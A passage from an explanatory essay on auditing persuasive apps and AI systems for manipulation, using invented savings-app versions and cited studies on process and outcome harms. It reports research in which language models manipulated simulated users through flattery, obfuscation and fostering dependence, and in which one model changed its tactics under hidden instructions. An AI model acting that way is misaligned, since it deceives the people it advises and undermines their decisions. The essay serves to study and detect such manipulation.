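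The case of Elisa, a calorie-counting app user with an eating disorder, shows how a harm can become predictable. Jacobs cites research finding that many people with eating disorders use MyFitnessPal and believe it contributes to their symptoms. One sufferer told an interviewer that seeing how far she had gone spurred her to fast for longer. Designers who had never considered such users might have pleaded ignorance before reading that research, but could hardly do so afterwards.

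A review should examine what happens to users who stop using a system, because some people harmed by an app can't easily delete it. Jacobs describes a person recovering from burnout whose return to work depends on using an app, and an employee who must repay her employer for the technology if she stops using it. Neither obstacle appears on the screen, so a reviewer who only tests the "delete" button will miss both.

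### Harm by process and harm by outcome

Elisa's app harms her even though she can see how it works, while Version D may leave a user better off even though it exploits anxiety. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) describes this difference by separating outcome harms, which come from what people are led to do or believe, from process harms, which come from the influence itself when it damages a person's ability to decide. On the paper's account, manipulation always involves process harm, while rational persuasion involves none but can still lead to outcome harm, as when someone follows good advice to cook a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

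The paper focuses on process for practical reasons. Outcomes vary from user to user, as Elisa's case shows. People also agree more readily that deception is harmful than that a particular outcome is, and developers can change how a system talks more easily than they can trace its effects on someone's life. The paper sorts the ways AI persuades into six groups, ranked by their risk of process harm. The savings-app examples here are invented.

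| Mechanism | Risk | Example in a savings app |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | Higher | Inventing an expert who recommends the app |
| Manipulative strategies | Higher | Exaggerating the danger of poverty |
| Seeming human | Intermediate | A chatbot that claims to worry about the user |
| Trust and rapport | Intermediate | Praising every deposit |
| Altering how choices appear | Intermediate | Preselecting saving |
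| Personalisation | Lower | Using the customer's own pension figures |

A reviewer has to look at how methods combine. One who used the ranking as a checklist could let version D through, because personalisation is at the bottom. El-Sayed and colleagues note that personalisation does little harm alone but makes other methods more effective, and that an anxious person may be easier to manipulate through fear. Examining process also cannot fully replace examining outcomes, since a reviewer who looked only at process would find little wrong with Elisa's badges. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* found that one is not a reliable guide to the other.

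### What inspection can establish

A reviewer can answer several questions without running an experiment. To find out *what the mechanism is*, the reviewer needs the design documents, the messages the system has sent, the rules for choosing them and the records of past tests. The makers of a learning system may not know why a message works, but they can usually say what information the system receives. If it receives signs of a user's mood, the reviewer has reason to investigate how it uses them.

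A review should examine whether users can leave a system as easily as they joined. The reviewer can count the screens and minutes that joining and leaving each take, then watch people who want to leave and record how many succeed. The participants should include people who use screen-reading software. The comparison should also cover fees, lost savings and an employer's demands.

To check whether *the claims are true and the emotions fitting*, the reviewer needs to do more than compare each sentence with the facts, because a true average can mislead. The reviewer can also ask users what they believe after using the system. If the best forecast puts their chance of poverty in old age at 20 per cent and they now put it at 45 per cent, the messages have probably frightened them too much, even if every sentence was accurate. The reviewer should also list what the system leaves out.

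AI models may mislead without stating obvious falsehoods. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) had 13 models advise simulated users in 1,000 situations, and another AI model scored the conversations for 15 manipulative strategies. The scoring model found no flat denials of fact in the 13,000 conversations. Flattery was among the most common strategies, and the models also used obfuscation and encouraged dependence. A fact-checker could miss all three. Because the users were simulated, the study does not show how people would respond.

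*What is the system optimised for, and who gains?* Reviewers can find evidence in the training objective, the instructions given to an AI model, the measures used to choose between designs in tests, and the company's fees and staff bonuses. Yue and colleagues found that one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, changed its manipulative tactics markedly when they changed the objective in instructions hidden from the user. A favourable review of a model therefore does not cover every app built on it, and the reviewer has to test the model with the instructions it will have in use.

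### What experiments can establish

*Does the effect survive disclosure?* *Nudgeability* sets a demanding standard for transparency. People must know that a nudge is present and what it is for, so that they can recognise how and why it would affect them. Many participants in past experiments did not understand the notices they saw. The makers should test the wording beforehand and rewrite it until nearly everyone understands it. If they instead discard the confused participants afterwards, they will be comparing unusually attentive people with everybody else.

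The notice may also persuade people by itself. Michaelsen cites an experiment in which the disclosure message had an effect of its own that was, if anything, larger than the default's. Separating the two takes four groups. These invented results are for version B, which preselects saving:

| Savers per 100 users | No default | Default | Effect of the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 30 | 80 | 50 |
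| Notice | 35 | 78 | 43 |

Disclosure reduced the default's effect by 7 percentage points. The default column shows a drop of only 2 savers in every 100 because the notice also led some people to save, which offset most of the loss.

A review should examine whether the system's effect shrinks when the reasons it gives are removed or made bad. If the system presents evidence, its makers can replace that evidence with something uninformative and see whether people still comply. They can test bad reasons without lying to anyone, because some users already have poor reasons to comply, such as savers with high-interest debts. If a savings app influences these users as strongly as everyone else, its influence does not depend on whether saving is a good idea.

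A reviewer who applies this test mechanically can wrongly condemn a product. The flashing pill cap has no evidence to remove, so the reviewer should also ask whether users already have their own reasons to act and only need reminding.

To learn whether the effect *falls hardest on people in a weak state*, the reviewer compares groups chosen to fit the mechanism. For version D these are anxious users and calm users, while for a page full of figures they might be people who are bad at arithmetic and people who are good at it. A larger effect on the weak group is a fault when the weakness makes people comply against their own reasons. It is not a fault in reminders, for example, because they should help forgetful people most.

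*Do informed users endorse the influence later?* The reviewer can explain the method to people who have used the system for a year, including those who have since left, and ask them separately whether they approve of the result and of the method. Disapproval is stronger evidence than approval, because the system may have shaped the approval.

### The four versions under review

The four versions of the savings app have the same success rate and survey results. The table gives invented results for the review. "Extra savers" means how many more people in every 100 save because of the app. In ordinary use, this number is 50.

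| Test | A: accurate projection | B: saving preselected | C: six screens to leave | D: messages timed to anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to leave and succeeded | 5 of 5 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 30 | 5 of 5 |
| Extra savers after disclosure | 50 | 43 | 48 | 18 |
| Believed risk of poverty (forecast: 20%; without the app: 5%) | 19% | 5% | 5% | 45% |
| Extra savers with the facts removed | 3 | No facts given | No facts given | 35 |
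| Extra savers among people with expensive debts | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Extra savers: most anxious fifth / the rest | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 62 / 47 |
| Makers' income | Fixed fee | Fixed fee | Share of savings | Share of savings |
| Informed users who approve of the method | 88% | 81% | 62% | 34% |

Version A, the most respectable version, works almost entirely through its facts and leaves people with roughly the right idea of their risk. But its projection shows only the pension, so it persuades people with expensive debts as often as anyone else. The makers can fix this in an afternoon by adding each user's debts. Suppose they do, and the number of extra savers in that group falls from 50 to 5. The projection's effect then depends on a reason that the old version left out.

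Version B has the same fault, but it has no projection that the makers could correct. Adding a line about debts would not reach users who never look at the setting. The makers could leave saving off for anyone who reports an expensive debt and tell everyone else plainly that saving is on. With those changes, the easy exit and the small loss after disclosure make a reasonable case for the default.

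Disclosure hardly affects version C, because users who know about the six screens still have to get through them. A reviewer who relied on disclosure alone would therefore approve an app in which a third of the people who try to leave fail. The remedy is to put the switch on one screen. If the number of people saving then falls from 80 to 70, the six screens had been preventing those ten people from leaving.

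In version D, the facts contribute little to the effect. Messages without them still produce 35 of the 50 extra savers if they arrive at anxious moments. The effect is largest among the most anxious users, users come to believe their risk is more than twice what the forecast supports, and most disapprove when they learn the method. Any one of these results might have an innocent explanation, but together they are strong evidence that the app exploits anxiety. When the messages arrive at random times, they produce 15 extra savers, which is a rough estimate of what an honest reminder would achieve. The makers would have to give up the other 35 unless users had knowingly agreed to the timing.

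Adding up passes and failures would hide all this. Version C fails fewer tests than version D, but someone who cannot get at their own money has a decisive complaint whatever the other results are.

### Costs and blind spots

In version B, the makers would need about 1,230 users in each of the four groups for these experiments, nearly 5,000 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a loss of 7 points. Half of these users would have no default, and on the figures above, more than 1,100 who would have saved with the default would not save. If saving is good for them, the experiments do some harm. A small company could reasonably begin with inspection and run experiments only where inspection leaves serious doubt.

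Protecting vulnerable users can also conflict with protecting privacy. To learn whether an app affects anxious people more, somebody has to find out who is anxious. The makers should ask volunteers who know what the study is for, and keep their answers from the team that writes the messages. Otherwise that team might use the answers to make version D more effective.

Short tests miss influence that builds slowly. El-Sayed and colleagues warn that an AI system can persuade people over long conversations, in steps too small to notice. The conversations in *CogManip* lasted only four turns. A learning system may also have changed by the time the reviewer reports. The abstract of *Ethical Reflections on Persuasive Technology* argues that such systems are difficult to assess with traditional ethical methods because they are unpredictable and many people share responsibility for them. Reviewers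 can repeat the tests after each major change and sample the messages sent in between. The company can name one person who must act on the findings. A rare message sent to a few people may still never appear in the sample.

Measurement will not settle every disagreement. A forecast can show that users overestimate their risk of poverty, but it can't show how worried a person with a 20 per cent risk ought to be.

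Designers who review their own work are poorly placed to notice its faults. Branch and colleagues interviewed 12 professionals, only half of whom had ever found it necessary to consider the ethics of their work. Branch and colleagues add that developers can easily classify their own work as something acceptable, such as marketing. For example, a team paid according to how much users save has a motive to describe six screens as a safeguard.

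Outside reviewers avoid some of this, but they rely on the company for access and perhaps for their fees. Makers who know the questions in advance can also design the system to pass, for example by adding an exit that is easy to use but hard to find. Reviewers should therefore choose some of the tests themselves and recruit some participants without the company's help, starting with people who have already tried to leave.
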